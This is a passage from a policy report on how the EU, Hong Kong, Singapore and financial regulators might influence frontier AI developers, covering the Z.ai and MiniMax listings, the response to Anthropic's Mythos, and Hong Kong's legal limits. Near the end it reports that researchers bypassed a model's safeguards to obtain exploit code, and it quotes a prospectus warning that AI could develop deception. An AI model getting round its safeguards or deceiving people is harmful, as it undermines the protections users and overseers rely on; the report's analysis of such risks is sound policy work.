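Researchers could send the same dangerous requests to the same version of a model from accounts in several countries. If the model refused only in Europe, Christoph would be right about that safeguard. If it refused everywhere, the cause would still be unclear, since the developer might have added the safeguard for its own reasons or because of Californian law. If the safeguard appeared worldwide soon after the AI Office demanded it, that would support Iradukunda.

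The different compute thresholds offer another way to check, because a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations gets extra scrutiny only in Europe. Researchers could compare how developers test these models with how they test similar ones just below 10²⁵. Kimi K2 Thinking would be a better comparison than Mistral Large 4, because Mistral has signed the Code and may apply its methods to smaller models too. If many new models were trained with just under 10²⁵ operations, that would suggest developers were changing their training to avoid the rules.

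The AI Office may eventually hold the most direct evidence. Reports from developers could show that a model failed a safety test, that the developer retrained it because of the Code, and that the retrained version was sold everywhere. One well-documented case would prove that the EU can change a frontier model. The Office could publish the number of such cases each year without revealing trade secrets.

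Studying documents is not enough to tell whether foreign rules change the model. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines references to the law on Hugging Face, which can help show whether awareness of the rules is spreading among people who share models. But a developer can mention the AI Act on a model's web page without changing the model. For open-weight models, researchers can check directly whether Europeans download the same file as everyone else, and whether that file lacks dangerous knowledge that an earlier version had.

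Some Chinese developers run one service for the mainland and another for customers overseas. A Hong Kong laboratory could work with researchers in Shenzhen to compare the two, which would be harder to do from Europe. If only the overseas service had a safeguard that the EU requires, the EU would have changed what people use in Paris and Jakarta but not in Shenzhen.

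## Has finance changed what frontier developers do?

Financial regulators and investors had two good opportunities to influence frontier developers in 2026. In January two Chinese developers, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, went public on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which could have refused to list them until they met its conditions. From April, regulators in several countries had to respond to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

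### What the two listings paid for

Z.ai's shares began trading on 8 January and MiniMax's a day later. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls them the first two companies in the world to go public with AI as their whole business.

In its prospectus, ZhipuAI (2025) offered 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each. The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), according to Conventus Law. More than HK$2.98 billion of that came from 11 cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before the public sale begins. The shares closed about 13% higher on their first day of trading.

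MiniMax expected to raise about HK$3.8 billion after costs from its Hong Kong IPO, according to Liao (2025), *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. It priced its shares at HK$165, the top of its range, and they more than doubled on the first day of trading.

Both companies planned to spend most of the money on research. Z.ai set aside HK$2.9 billion, about 70% of what it raised after costs, to develop general-purpose models. It spent RMB3.18 billion on research and development in 2025, so at that rate that sum would last about ten months. MiniMax planned to spend around 90% of its proceeds on research, enough for nearly two years at its 2025 rate. The one clear effect of finance on training is therefore that investors in Hong Kong paid for more of it.

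There is no public record of an investor demanding a safety measure in return for its money. The cornerstone investors were in the best position to ask, since they supplied over two-thirds of the money Z.ai raised, although Hong Kong's guidance does not let them take board seats. The largest dollar investor in MiniMax's share sale, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, put in $65 million for about 1% of a company worth up to $6.5 billion, whose founders hold shares with extra votes.

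### What investors learned about safety

MiniMax warned investors that people could use its products for fraud, fake images and cyberattacks. It said its chatbots might encourage self-harm or make children emotionally dependent, and that users had already sued other AI companies over such harms. It also warned that advanced systems could develop abilities their developers had not expected, "such as strategic planning or deception", and that competition between companies could make the dangers worse.

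Safety researchers do have these concerns, but MiniMax's warnings are too general to be much use to an investor. The company gave no test results to support them and did not describe a result that would stop it from releasing a model.

MiniMax was far more specific about copyright. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September 2025 over videos and images of their characters. MiniMax told investors that the complaint listed about 500 works and that American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each, so the worst case was $75 million and a court order. By comparison, MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025. It also warned that a court could make it remove data and retrain its models. That would be a real change to training, but the cause would be copyright law, not the stock exchange.

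According to ChinaTalk, Z.ai's prospectus says the company expects language models to develop in five stages, ending with self-perception and consciousness, and tells investors it cannot guarantee reaching the last two stages. Z.ai also presents itself as the only major Chinese developer to take safety seriously in the international sense. Its main evidence is that it signed the Seoul safety commitments, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) confirms that no other Chinese company did so at the summit. But Z.ai signed them 20 months before it listed, so the listing cannot have caused it to sign. Z.ai may now have another reason to keep the commitments, because it has advertised them to shareholders.

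MiniMax's largest source of revenue is the companion app Talkie (Xingye in China), which had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. The company looks forward to everyone having an AI companion that "truly knows them", an attitude ChinaTalk finds naive. The warnings about emotional dependence therefore concern the product where restrictions would hurt MiniMax's revenue most.

Apple had more effect on MiniMax's Talkie app than the Hong Kong stock exchange did. In December 2024, Apple removed a version of the app from its App Store in some countries, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. MiniMax changed some features, partly to manage risks better, and an updated version was available about two months later. Apple did not explain the removal, so it may not have been about safety. Still, losing access to customers led MiniMax to change the app, and nothing public suggests that the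 exchange asked for a similar change before listing the company.

### What the exchange asked for

The exchange's tests for these companies were mainly financial. MiniMax's 2024 revenue of US$30.5 million was just below the HK$250 million that Chapter 18C requires of a commercial company, so it had to list as a pre-commercial company. Z.ai told investors that its products had not needed regulatory approval. The exchange therefore had no outside assessment of their safety like the one a drug regulator provides when it reviews a biotechnology company's trials.

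The general duty to disclose material risks best explains the safety warnings. The exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission both disclaimed responsibility for the contents of Z.ai's prospectus, as they do for every company. Exchange staff may have requested fuller warnings, but the exchange does not publish its questions to applicants. Such a request would have improved the prospectus but would not have changed Z.ai's models.

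Listed companies in Hong Kong must also report each year on environmental, social and governance matters. Z.ai's board approved its first such report in March 2026. It includes exact figures for 2025, such as 596.41 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 20,035.5 tonnes of water and 1,124,032 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

The electricity figure works out at an average of 128 kilowatts, enough to run roughly a hundred advanced AI chips with their cooling. Z.ai must have used far more to train its models. It probably rents computing power from cloud companies and has not yet counted its suppliers' emissions. The figures it disclosed under the exchange's rules are therefore exact but leave out most of the energy used for its main product.

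Z.ai's account of safety has a similar weakness. An ethics committee reviews models before development and before launch. An internal team attacks the models to find faults, and a filter uses a list of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. The company bans customers from using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons. It is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and does not establish that any model is safe.

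The section on technology ethics contains no results from tests for dangerous capabilities and does not mention the Seoul commitments. Several of the measures would exist without the listing, because mainland law already requires AI services to control their content. Z.ai's instructions for labeling training data refer to the "core socialist values" in that law. The listing probably led Z.ai to describe its procedures in more detail, but there is no sign that Z.ai adopted them because of it.

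A stock exchange that can require companies to report their water use could also require developers to report the results of safety tests. It would have to specify which models to test. Otherwise, a developer could report on a minor model and leave out its best one, much as the electricity figure leaves out the rented computers.

### What has happened since

After launching its GLM-5 model, Z.ai admitted to unclear rules, a slow rollout and a badly designed upgrade for existing users, and offered compensation and refunds. Its shares fell 22.76% in a day, according to The Standard's *Zhipu apologises for three GLM 5 missteps unveils compensation plan*. They had still more than doubled since the start of February, so some investors may have been taking profits. If the apology did contribute, shareholders were reacting to poor customer service, which directly threatens revenue. They might react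 less to a dangerous capability that mostly endangered other people.

In its later results announcement, Z.ai explains its strategy with a formula in which the commercial value of advanced AI equals "Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". The company is telling investors that it will earn more by making its models more capable and getting customers to use them more.

In August 2026, MiniMax asked its shareholders to revise the limits on its regular dealings with a connected company and to renew the board's authority to issue new shares (*Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*, 2026). Hong Kong's rules give shareholders a vote on such matters, with advice from an independent financial adviser, to keep insiders from enriching themselves at other shareholders' expense. Shareholders have no similar vote on whether to release a model.

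The request also suggests that investors can still influence a company after it lists. A developer that loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year has to keep raising money, and investors can set new conditions each time. So far, there is no public report of investors, the exchange or the SFC getting either company to delay, restrict or retrain a model.

### Developers can choose another exchange

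Z.ai's sale was close in size to the earlier $600 million example. That example's $20 million safety condition would have cost Z.ai 3.6% of what it raised.

The company could have afforded the imagined safeguard. At the first day's closing price, the shares it sold were worth about HK$573 million (US$73 million) more than buyers had paid for them, over three times the safeguard's cost. But companies often underprice their shares on other exchanges too, and a company that could afford a condition in Hong Kong might still refuse it if Shanghai had no such condition.

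Shanghai is a serious alternative to Hong Kong for Chinese developers that want to list. Z.ai made a preliminary filing for a mainland listing in April 2025, then chose Hong Kong to attract more overseas investors, according to ChinaTalk. In June 2025 China's securities regulator extended to AI developers a Shanghai listing route for unprofitable companies. Investor demand there can be very high. Shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai that December.

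Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, filed for a Hong Kong listing in September 2026 but has also shown interest in Shanghai, and DeepSeek prefers Shanghai. Mainland companies need Beijing's approval to list in Hong Kong, so neither can make the choice alone. American developers plan to list in the United States, so a safety condition in Hong Kong would not apply to them.

Hong Kong therefore has the most influence over Chinese developers that want foreign shareholders. Z.ai wanted them enough to change its plans, and an American listing was hardly realistic after the United States put the company on an export blacklist in January 2025. The Hong Kong exchange could probably have asked Z.ai to publish test results, a small burden, without losing the listing. It would have less leverage to ask the same of DeepSeek.

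### Mythos and the defence of banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Banks depend on this software. Many also run old programs that their suppliers no longer patch, so an attacker with a similar model could find vulnerabilities faster than a bank could fix them.

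Financial regulators reacted quickly. Canada's bank supervisor published a bulletin that month and updated it in July, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. The bulletin names Mythos and warns that it can find and combine flaws "at machine speed". It refers banks to three existing guidelines on technology and cyber risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers, so the supervisor did not need new powers to act.

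Britain took the same approach. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on what firms should do under existing rules. Boards must understand the risks from frontier AI well enough to set a strategy. Firms should consider the threat when deciding what to spend, particularly on systems that no longer receive fixes, and should consider whether their insurance is suitable. The Bank of England also held meetings about Mythos.

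The HKMA set up a task force and is planning to address the same danger by testing how banks recover from a cyber breach. Singapore's authorities also took measures.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), set out similar priorities in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild important systems and data from "bare metal" after an attack, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). This means wiping the machines and reinstalling everything from clean copies, because an attacker may have hidden something in the operating system that an ordinary repair would not remove.

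Bailey also warned that repairing software faster could cause new problems. If each urgent repair had a 1% chance of causing an outage, a bank that installed 20 in a month would have an 18% chance of at least one outage. If AI found so many flaws that the bank had to install 200 in a month, the chance would rise to 87%. Testing each repair first would reduce the risk, but it would also give attackers more time to use the flaw.

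Regulators have clearly changed what they ask of banks, but there is less evidence about how much safer the banks are. The documents mostly contain instructions, and results from exercises such as the HKMA's would be better evidence. Supervisors also lag behind banks in adopting AI, according to survey findings. An official with little experience of these models may find it hard to judge whether a bank's defences would work against one, or to question a developer's account of what its model can do.

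### Who gets access to Mythos

After Bailey pushed for a meeting, Anthropic agreed to brief the FSB on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. This is the clearest case of a financial regulator getting a frontier developer to do something, though neither Bailey nor the FSB could have ordered the company to attend.

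The briefing could be useful to Hong Kong, which has its own seat on the FSB. The HKMA would struggle to get a private meeting with Anthropic about an unreleased model, but through the FSB it can learn from one that a more influential regulator arranged. (China is also a member, which may limit how much an American company is willing to reveal there.)

No public account shows that the briefing changed who could use Mythos. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations from its announcement, before the regulators responded. According to Wealth Professional, the American government then tightly controlled the rollout and at one point allowed access only to US nationals.

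Financial regulators also have a reason to want wider access to models like Mythos, at least for banks. A bank with Mythos can look for flaws in its own systems before criminals get a similar model. British banks were among those that lacked access. If finance does influence the release of such models, it may get more organisations approved to use them rather than keep a dangerous model off the market.

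In his letter to the G20, Bailey went beyond banks and wrote that many jurisdictions lacked the procedures to manage "the development, release, and deployment" of advanced models (Pinsent Masons). He warned that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*) and asked governments to support safe and responsible release as a priority (FSB, 2026).

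The FSB's draft practices in June had been about how financial firms use AI, but Bailey was now telling finance ministers that how developers release models is a matter of financial stability. Finance ministers have more political weight than most technology regulators, and the G20 includes the United States and China.

But the letter did not propose a test that a model must pass or a body that could delay its release. The FSB promised only to consider what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", and it has no authority over AI developers. The AI document Bailey sent with another letter to the G20 in October was the final version of the practices for financial firms, according to the FSB's *Financial Innovation*. No published evidence connects either letter to a developer's decision to delay or restrict a model.

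### No sign of a change in training

There is also no published case of a financial regulator getting Anthropic or any other frontier developer to train a model differently. The response to Mythos was an attempt to prepare banks for the model's abilities, not to change them.

That was reasonable for a bank supervisor, which can order a bank to replace an old system but cannot order Anthropic to remove a capability. Banks might not want it removed anyway. A model that is good at writing and repairing software will usually also be good at finding flaws in it, and banks are willing to pay for those skills, which gives developers a reason to keep improving the abilities that worry bank supervisors.

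Finance could have a much larger effect on training if the money ran out. In the same letter, Bailey warned about high valuations for AI companies, investors borrowing to buy shares, and AI companies and cloud providers investing in one another. A sharp fall in share prices would make it harder for developers to pay for large training runs. But nobody would be choosing which models to delay, and a developer short of money might cut its safety research before the work that brings in customers.

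## How free is Hong Kong to act?

Hong Kong has its own seat on the Financial Stability Board, which is unusual for a place that is not a country. It has the seat because the Basic Law lets it deal with foreigners on money and trade. Beijing keeps diplomacy and defence, and AI policy involves these as well as money and trade.

### What the Basic Law allows

Article 151, as printed in China Daily's *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (2016), lets the city sign agreements on its own under the name "Hong Kong, China". It can do so in "appropriate fields", including the economy, trade, finance, shipping, communications, tourism, culture and sport. The list leaves out science and technology, but the word "including" means other fields may qualify, and an agreement on how banks should test AI would count as finance.

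Article 152 of the Basic Law lets Hong Kong join international organisations in its own right if they are not limited to states. It is a full member of the World Trade Organization and of APEC, the forum for Pacific economies, according to *External Affairs and HKSAR's Status as an International City* (2017), published in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's Basic Law Bulletin. In bodies limited to states, such as the World Health Organization, its officials usually sit in the Chinese delegation. By 2017 Hong Kong had more than 240 agreements with foreign governments, and more than 250 multilateral conventions applied there, including some that did not apply in the rest of China.

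On other matters, Hong Kong needs Beijing's authorisation or help. The Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *HKSAR's External Affairs* lists air services, visa-free travel and legal assistance between courts. Beijing also decides whether a treaty that China joins will apply in Hong Kong, though it consults the city's government first. Any foreign consulate or other official mission in the city needs Beijing's approval.

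On a plain reading, these articles would divide decisions about AI as follows.

| What Hong Kong might want to do | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Agree with Singapore on shared tests for AI in banking | Hong Kong |
| Join the international network of AI testing institutes | Hong Kong and the network's members |
| Let a foreign government's AI institute open an office in the city | Beijing |
| Speak at the UN's dialogue on AI | Beijing, because Hong Kong would be part of its delegation |
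| Apply an AI treaty that China has signed | Beijing, after consulting Hong Kong |

Hong Kong may be eligible to join the testing network. The EU is a member, so membership is evidently not limited to states, and the Basic Law allows Hong Kong to belong to bodies that China has not joined. Persuading the United States to accept an institute from a Chinese city would be harder.

Hong Kong already uses its APEC seat to talk about AI. *Speech by the Assistant Commissioner (Mainland and Industry Collaboration), Ms Cari Wu* (Wu, 2026) described the city's computing facilities, research and training to other members' officials in February, and she spoke at another session in July. Both speeches were mostly about building an AI industry. The seat also depends on the host's goodwill. When the United States hosted the 2023 APEC summit in San Francisco, it did not invite Hong Kong's leader, John Lee,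 whom it had sanctioned in 2020. Paul Chan, the Financial Secretary, went instead.

Hong Kong's courts have a similar mixture of freedom and dependence. They decide ordinary cases without appeal to Beijing, but the Standing Committee of China's national legislature has the final power to interpret the Basic Law. This power has affected at least one commercial dispute, in which an American investment fund tried to enforce arbitration awards against the Democratic Republic of the Congo by seizing money in Hong Kong. In 2011 Hong Kong's top court asked the Standing Committee whether the city could have its own rule on suing foreign states. The Standing Committee said the city had to follow China's rule, which at the time protected foreign governments even in commercial cases, and the fund lost. A dispute between a Shenzhen developer and a Jakarta retailer would not normally raise such a question,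 but a dispute with a foreign government that had bought an AI system might.

### What the government plans to do about AI

Lee set out the government's current AI policy in his annual Policy Address on 16 September 2026. 香港商報's *施政報告2026｜加大推動各行各業應用AI 推動全民AI培訓* (2026) gives the text of the section on AI, which has seven lines of action on risk:

1. Fight crime that uses AI, including through possible new offences for pornographic deepfakes and a law to remove financial scams from the internet.
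2. Protect children, starting with a study of how they use social media and talk to AI.
3. Create a framework for AI ethics, beginning with the services that the government buys.
4. Help each industry write its own guidelines and certification schemes.
5. Work out who is liable when an AI product causes an accident.
6. Publish safety guidelines for AI agents in 2027, based on trials inside the government.
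7. Study the effects of widespread AI use, particularly on jobs.

The Chief Secretary, the city's second most senior official, coordinates the work. A new AI commissioner in the Digital Policy Office will help government departments carry it out, according to *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026), the government's summary. Earlier in the year, AI Safety HK had listed the lack of a dedicated AI oversight body among Hong Kong's gaps. The commissioner fills only part of that gap, because the government has not announced that the role will have any powers over companies.

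The purchasing rule has more force. A few pilot departments will require companies bidding to provide AI services for the public to follow the Digital Policy Office's guidelines, which are otherwise voluntary. Bidders must also declare that their technology is safe and ethical. The government plans to require the declarations in every department later. Lee described the policy more broadly at a press conference, saying the government would require strict declarations for any AI product it bought, according to *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026).

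The review of existing law began in March, when Paul Lam, the Secretary for Justice, chaired a meeting to set up a working group. Each department examines the laws it is responsible for, and the Department of Justice coordinates (Hong Kong Government, 2026). The group's full name includes the words "to Support Wider Application of AI" (*SJ convenes meeting on AI*, 2026), so its first purpose is to find laws that hinder AI, although Lam also wanted proper controls.

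The group had reviewed more than 600 ordinances by early November (星島日報, *法律周2026探討AI挑戰 林定國強調法律界須堅守以人為本與誠信原則*, 2026). On 2 December Lam called this an initial review and said the government was considering new or amended laws on AI (东方财富网, *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例*, 2026). He had said in June that the choice between legislation and softer measures would depend on the level of risk, and that deepfake fraud, for example, might require a law (香港中通社, *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能*, 2026). The Digital Policy Office (2026) also prefers a "risk-based, flexible governance framework" to strict uniform rules.

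None of these plans is about frontier models or the companies that train them, so no developer would have to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report an accident or tell Hong Kong anything before a release. Nearly all of the policy concerns use at home, in the sense given at the start of this report.

Two of the plans could still affect developers. The company that bids to supply a government chatbot will often be a local firm building on another company's model, and it can hardly declare the chatbot safe without information from the model's developer. The government has described this safety declaration only in general terms, so officials could use it to ask for the developer's safety framework and test results without a new law.

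Liability could matter more. If a travel agency's AI agent booked a thousand customers onto the wrong flights, the law could make the agency pay, or the firm that built the agent, or the developer of the underlying model. Developers who could be liable would have a financial reason to fix the fault, but they might stop selling in a market as small as Hong Kong. Lam's working group has not yet proposed who should be liable, and the current government's term ends in mid-2027, so the next government may have to decide.

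### Beijing decides which developers can list

The stock exchange gives Hong Kong its most direct contact with Chinese frontier developers, but mainland companies cannot list there without Beijing's approval. Since March 2023, mainland companies listing outside the mainland, including in Hong Kong, have had to register their plans with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). They must file within three working days of applying to the exchange. The CSRC can consult other ministries, and the government can stop a listing on national security grounds. Approval matters most for companies in strategic sectors (China Money Network, 2026), which include AI.

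Beijing has also changed the legal structure of companies that list in Hong Kong. Foreigners have usually invested in Chinese technology firms through a holding company in a place whose company law they know, such as the Cayman Islands. The holding company controls the mainland business through shares or contracts. MiniMax listed with this structure in January. Moonshot unwound a similar offshore structure because of new Chinese rules before filing confidentially for an IPO in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

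In such a restructuring, investors typically exchange their offshore shares for shares in the mainland company. That company is subject to mainland corporate law and currency controls, and Beijing can more easily see who owns it. The process can be slow and expensive because every investor has to agree to new terms. Moonshot was raising money at a valuation above $30 billion in July, and it still restructured its ownership to satisfy mainland regulators. No Hong Kong rule is known to have made a frontier developer do anything comparable.

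DeepSeek's fundraising shows how Beijing can gain influence over a company before it lists anywhere. In June DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, raising $7.4 billion. China Money Network reports that commercial investors accepted non-voting shares that they cannot sell for five years. The state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got voting rights and no such restriction. A Hong Kong fund that wanted DeepSeek to test its models more carefully could have asked before investing, but under the commercial investors' terms it would have no vote afterwards.

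Beijing's control could also stop Chinese developers from avoiding Hong Kong's safety conditions by listing in Shanghai instead. The CSRC oversees listings there too, and could support the same conditions in both cities. Hong Kong might therefore achieve more with a disclosure rule that the CSRC is willing to copy than with a stricter one that applies only in Hong Kong.

Hong Kong's stock exchange plans to consult in the first half of 2027 on Chapter 18C, its listing rules for specialist technology companies, including the minimum market value, according to 金融界's *香港特区行政长官发表《2026年施政报告》* (2026). The consultation is meant to make Hong Kong more competitive, so a safety requirement would go against its general direction. But anyone can respond, which creates an opportunity to propose, for example, that developers publish test results.

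### How the United States treats Hong Kong

American frontier developers mostly do not serve Hong Kong. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from places it does not support, including Hong Kong. Anthropic also left the city off its list of supported places, and in September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies with majority owners in places such as mainland China, wherever the companies operate. In 2025 Google's list of supported places for its Gemini programming interface also omitted Hong Kong. Microsoft, however, continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Hong Kong businesses through its cloud service after OpenAI's block.

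Hong Kong's regulators have little leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies have chosen not to enter its market and so have little direct business there to lose. The regulators can still influence Microsoft, or a bank that uses an American model through Microsoft's cloud.

American law treats Hong Kong as part of China for most purposes relevant to AI policy. In July 2020, two weeks after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, President Trump declared that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment. That December, the Commerce Department stopped treating it as a separate destination for export licences. The American restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, introduced in October 2022, therefore covered Hong Kong from the start.

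American export controls on chips would affect even a modest testing laboratory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory at half a byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need ten of them just to load the model, and an American licence to import them. The United States used to refuse almost all applications to export such chips to China, but in January 2026 it began considering H200 licences case by case. A Hong Kong laboratory could instead use Chinese chips or rent computers abroad, though renting would make it harder to control where a sensitive model was stored.

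American investment rules make a Hong Kong listing more valuable to some Chinese AI developers. Since January 2025 the rules have barred Americans from making private investments in companies from mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau that develop AI systems using more than 10²⁵ operations. Americans must also report investments in developers of smaller systems above 10²³. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max is above the higher threshold and Kimi K2 Thinking is between the two. The rules exempt shares that trade on a stock exchange, including Hong Kong's, so an American fund that cannot invest in a Chinese developer privately may be able to buy its shares once they trade there. This gives the exchange slightly more room to ask developers for something in return for a listing.

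Suspected chip smuggling makes Americans less willing to trust the city. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case about a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that one of the accused had worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. Hong Kong licenses trade in sensitive goods under its own law, but its government says it enforces UN sanctions, not sanctions other countries impose on their own. An American official may conclude that Hong Kong would do little to stop a shipment that broke only American rules.

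None of this is evidence against a university researcher in Hong Kong who wants to test a model. But licensing officials consider the destination as well as the applicant, and a developer's security team will probably do the same before sharing an unreleased model.

### A channel to Chinese developers

Some people see Hong Kong's closeness to Beijing as its main advantage. On 2 December Lam told a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that the city could be an important platform for global dialogue because of its links to both the mainland and the rest of the world. Harry Shum, who chairs the university's council and used to lead AI research at Microsoft, also cited the city's common-law system as an advantage (法治日报's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026)). Both have an interest in promoting the city, so its institutions' actions are better evidence.

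Hong Kong's financial regulators and courts have been willing to act against powerful mainland companies. In 2018 the Securities and Futures Commission fined an arm of the state-owned China Construction Bank HK$24 million for failing to check a company properly before its planned listing. In January 2024 a Hong Kong judge ordered the liquidation of Evergrande, once one of China's largest property developers, although most of its assets were on the mainland, where the order was hard to enforce. A Chinese AI developer that misled investors could reasonably expect Hong Kong's regulators and courts to act against it too.

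Beijing also shares some of the aims of foreign safety researchers. In September 2025 Chinese standards officials published a second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A Hong Kong laboratory that tested Chinese models for these dangers would help carry out national policy. Mainland developers might give it access they would refuse to a foreign government, because Beijing would not see the testing as a threat.

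### The limits of an independent voice

Sceptics reply that Beijing trusts Hong Kong because the city no longer contradicts it. Since 2021 a committee has vetted every candidate for the legislature to ensure that only "patriots" govern. In the 2026 Policy Address, Lee called China's sovereignty, security and development interests the highest principle of "one country, two systems", the policy behind Hong Kong's separate institutions. On the same day he published the city's first five-year plan, which follows the national one.

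National security law creates a particular problem for AI testing. Beijing's 2020 law sets sentences of up to life in prison for collusion with foreign forces. Hong Kong's 2024 ordinance added to the offences involving state secrets. Under the ordinance, information about China's technological development can be a state secret if releasing it without authority would be likely to endanger national security.

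Suppose researchers in Hong Kong find that a leading Chinese model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They would want to warn the developer and other governments, and later publish enough for others to check the result. Prosecutors might never object, and there is no known case against an AI researcher under the ordinance. But the researchers could not be sure of that in advance, and a cautious university might tell them to ask permission first or to work on something else. The developer's competitors abroad would then have reason to doubt any favourable result the researchers published.

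The government's powers have continued to grow. RTHK's *Work to improve HK's legal system will continue* (June 2026) reported on new subsidiary legislation that lets the Chief Executive certify that a criminal offence involves national security. Judges in national security cases come from a list the Chief Executive designates, and defendants find it much harder to get bail. Two British judges resigned from Hong Kong's top court in June 2024. One of them, Jonathan Sumption, wrote that the rule of law was profoundly compromised in any area about which the government felt strongly. The other, Lawrence Collins, cited the political situation but said he still had full confidence in the court and its members' independence.

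National security rules have also affected Google, an American company that develops AI. In May 2024 a Hong Kong court banned people from sharing the protest song "Glory to Hong Kong" for seditious purposes, and Google's YouTube then blocked 32 videos of it in the city. The videos stayed available elsewhere, so the court order changed only what people in Hong Kong could see. A company that offered a chatbot in Hong Kong could face similar demands about what the chatbot says.

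American sanctions add a practical difficulty. Lam is in charge of the AI law review and was promoting Hong Kong as a neutral platform in December, but the United States sanctioned him in March 2025 over his part in national security cases. Americans generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions. An American developer invited to an event Lam was hosting would want a lawyer's advice before accepting, and might find it easier to decline.

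Both views are convincing, but they are about different subjects. Hong Kong's institutions seem fairly independent on ordinary commercial questions, such as whether a prospectus is misleading or a contract is valid. They have little independence where Beijing sees a political or security interest. Frontier AI raises both kinds of question. Checking whether Z.ai's prospectus describes its tests accurately looks like ordinary financial regulation, but delaying DeepSeek's listing because its newest model is dangerous would interfere with a company in which the state has invested.

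Hong Kong has not yet tried anything that would show how far it is free to act. The clearest sign of independence would be an official body in the city publishing an unfavourable safety result about a leading mainland model. This would be stronger evidence if the developer then fixed the problem and Beijing did not punish anyone.

### What Singapore can do that Hong Kong cannot

Singapore is similar to Hong Kong in size, wealth and dependence on trade, but it is a sovereign state.

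| | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| AI treaties | Beijing decides whether they apply | Its own government signs them |
| United Nations | Part of the Chinese delegation | Its own seat |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Not a member | Member |
| American frontier models | OpenAI and Anthropic have excluded it | Widely available |
| American chip controls | The same as for mainland China | Much lighter |
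| American investment limits | Apply to its AI companies | Generally apply only to companies with Chinese ties |
| Listings of Chinese frontier developers | Z.ai and MiniMax | None |

Singapore's advantages over Hong Kong are greatest in dealing with Americans. OpenAI has an office there, and the government can invite American developers to test a model without another government's permission. Its testing institute can also publish a result that embarrasses a Chinese or American company, though it would have to consider the effect on relations with that company's government. Like Hong Kong, Singapore has strict laws on speech and security, but its own leaders decide how to use them.

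In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Singapore, like Hong Kong, does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. By prosecuting the alleged deception under its own law, Singapore gave American officials some reason to trust it without accepting that American rules applied there.

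A base in Singapore does not put a Chinese company beyond Beijing's reach. Manus, a developer of AI agents that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Singapore can offer such a company access to American customers and models, but Beijing may still have a say over its staff, technology and owners.

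Hong Kong's advantage over Singapore is its closer connection to developers that remain in China. Z.ai and MiniMax are already listed on its exchange and subject to its rules, Moonshot has applied to list there, and mainland companies are used to its lawyers and banks. Singapore has nothing equivalent, and its membership in Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, may make Beijing more suspicious of it.

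The two cities could therefore divide the work. A laboratory in Singapore could test American models before release, while one in Hong Kong ran the same tests on Chinese models. They could exchange methods and scores without sharing the unreleased models. The National University of Singapore, Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised the December forum, so they already have the contacts to start with models anyone can download.

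## Can an outside jurisdiction withstand retaliation or loss of access?

Singapore's access to American frontier models gives it an advantage over Hong Kong, but it could lose that access suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the whole world lost access to two of the most capable models within hours of an order from the American government. Until then, governments that wanted to regulate American technology companies had mostly worried about tariffs, which the United States had often threatened and sometimes imposed.

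### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the American government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,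 so it shut down both models for everyone.

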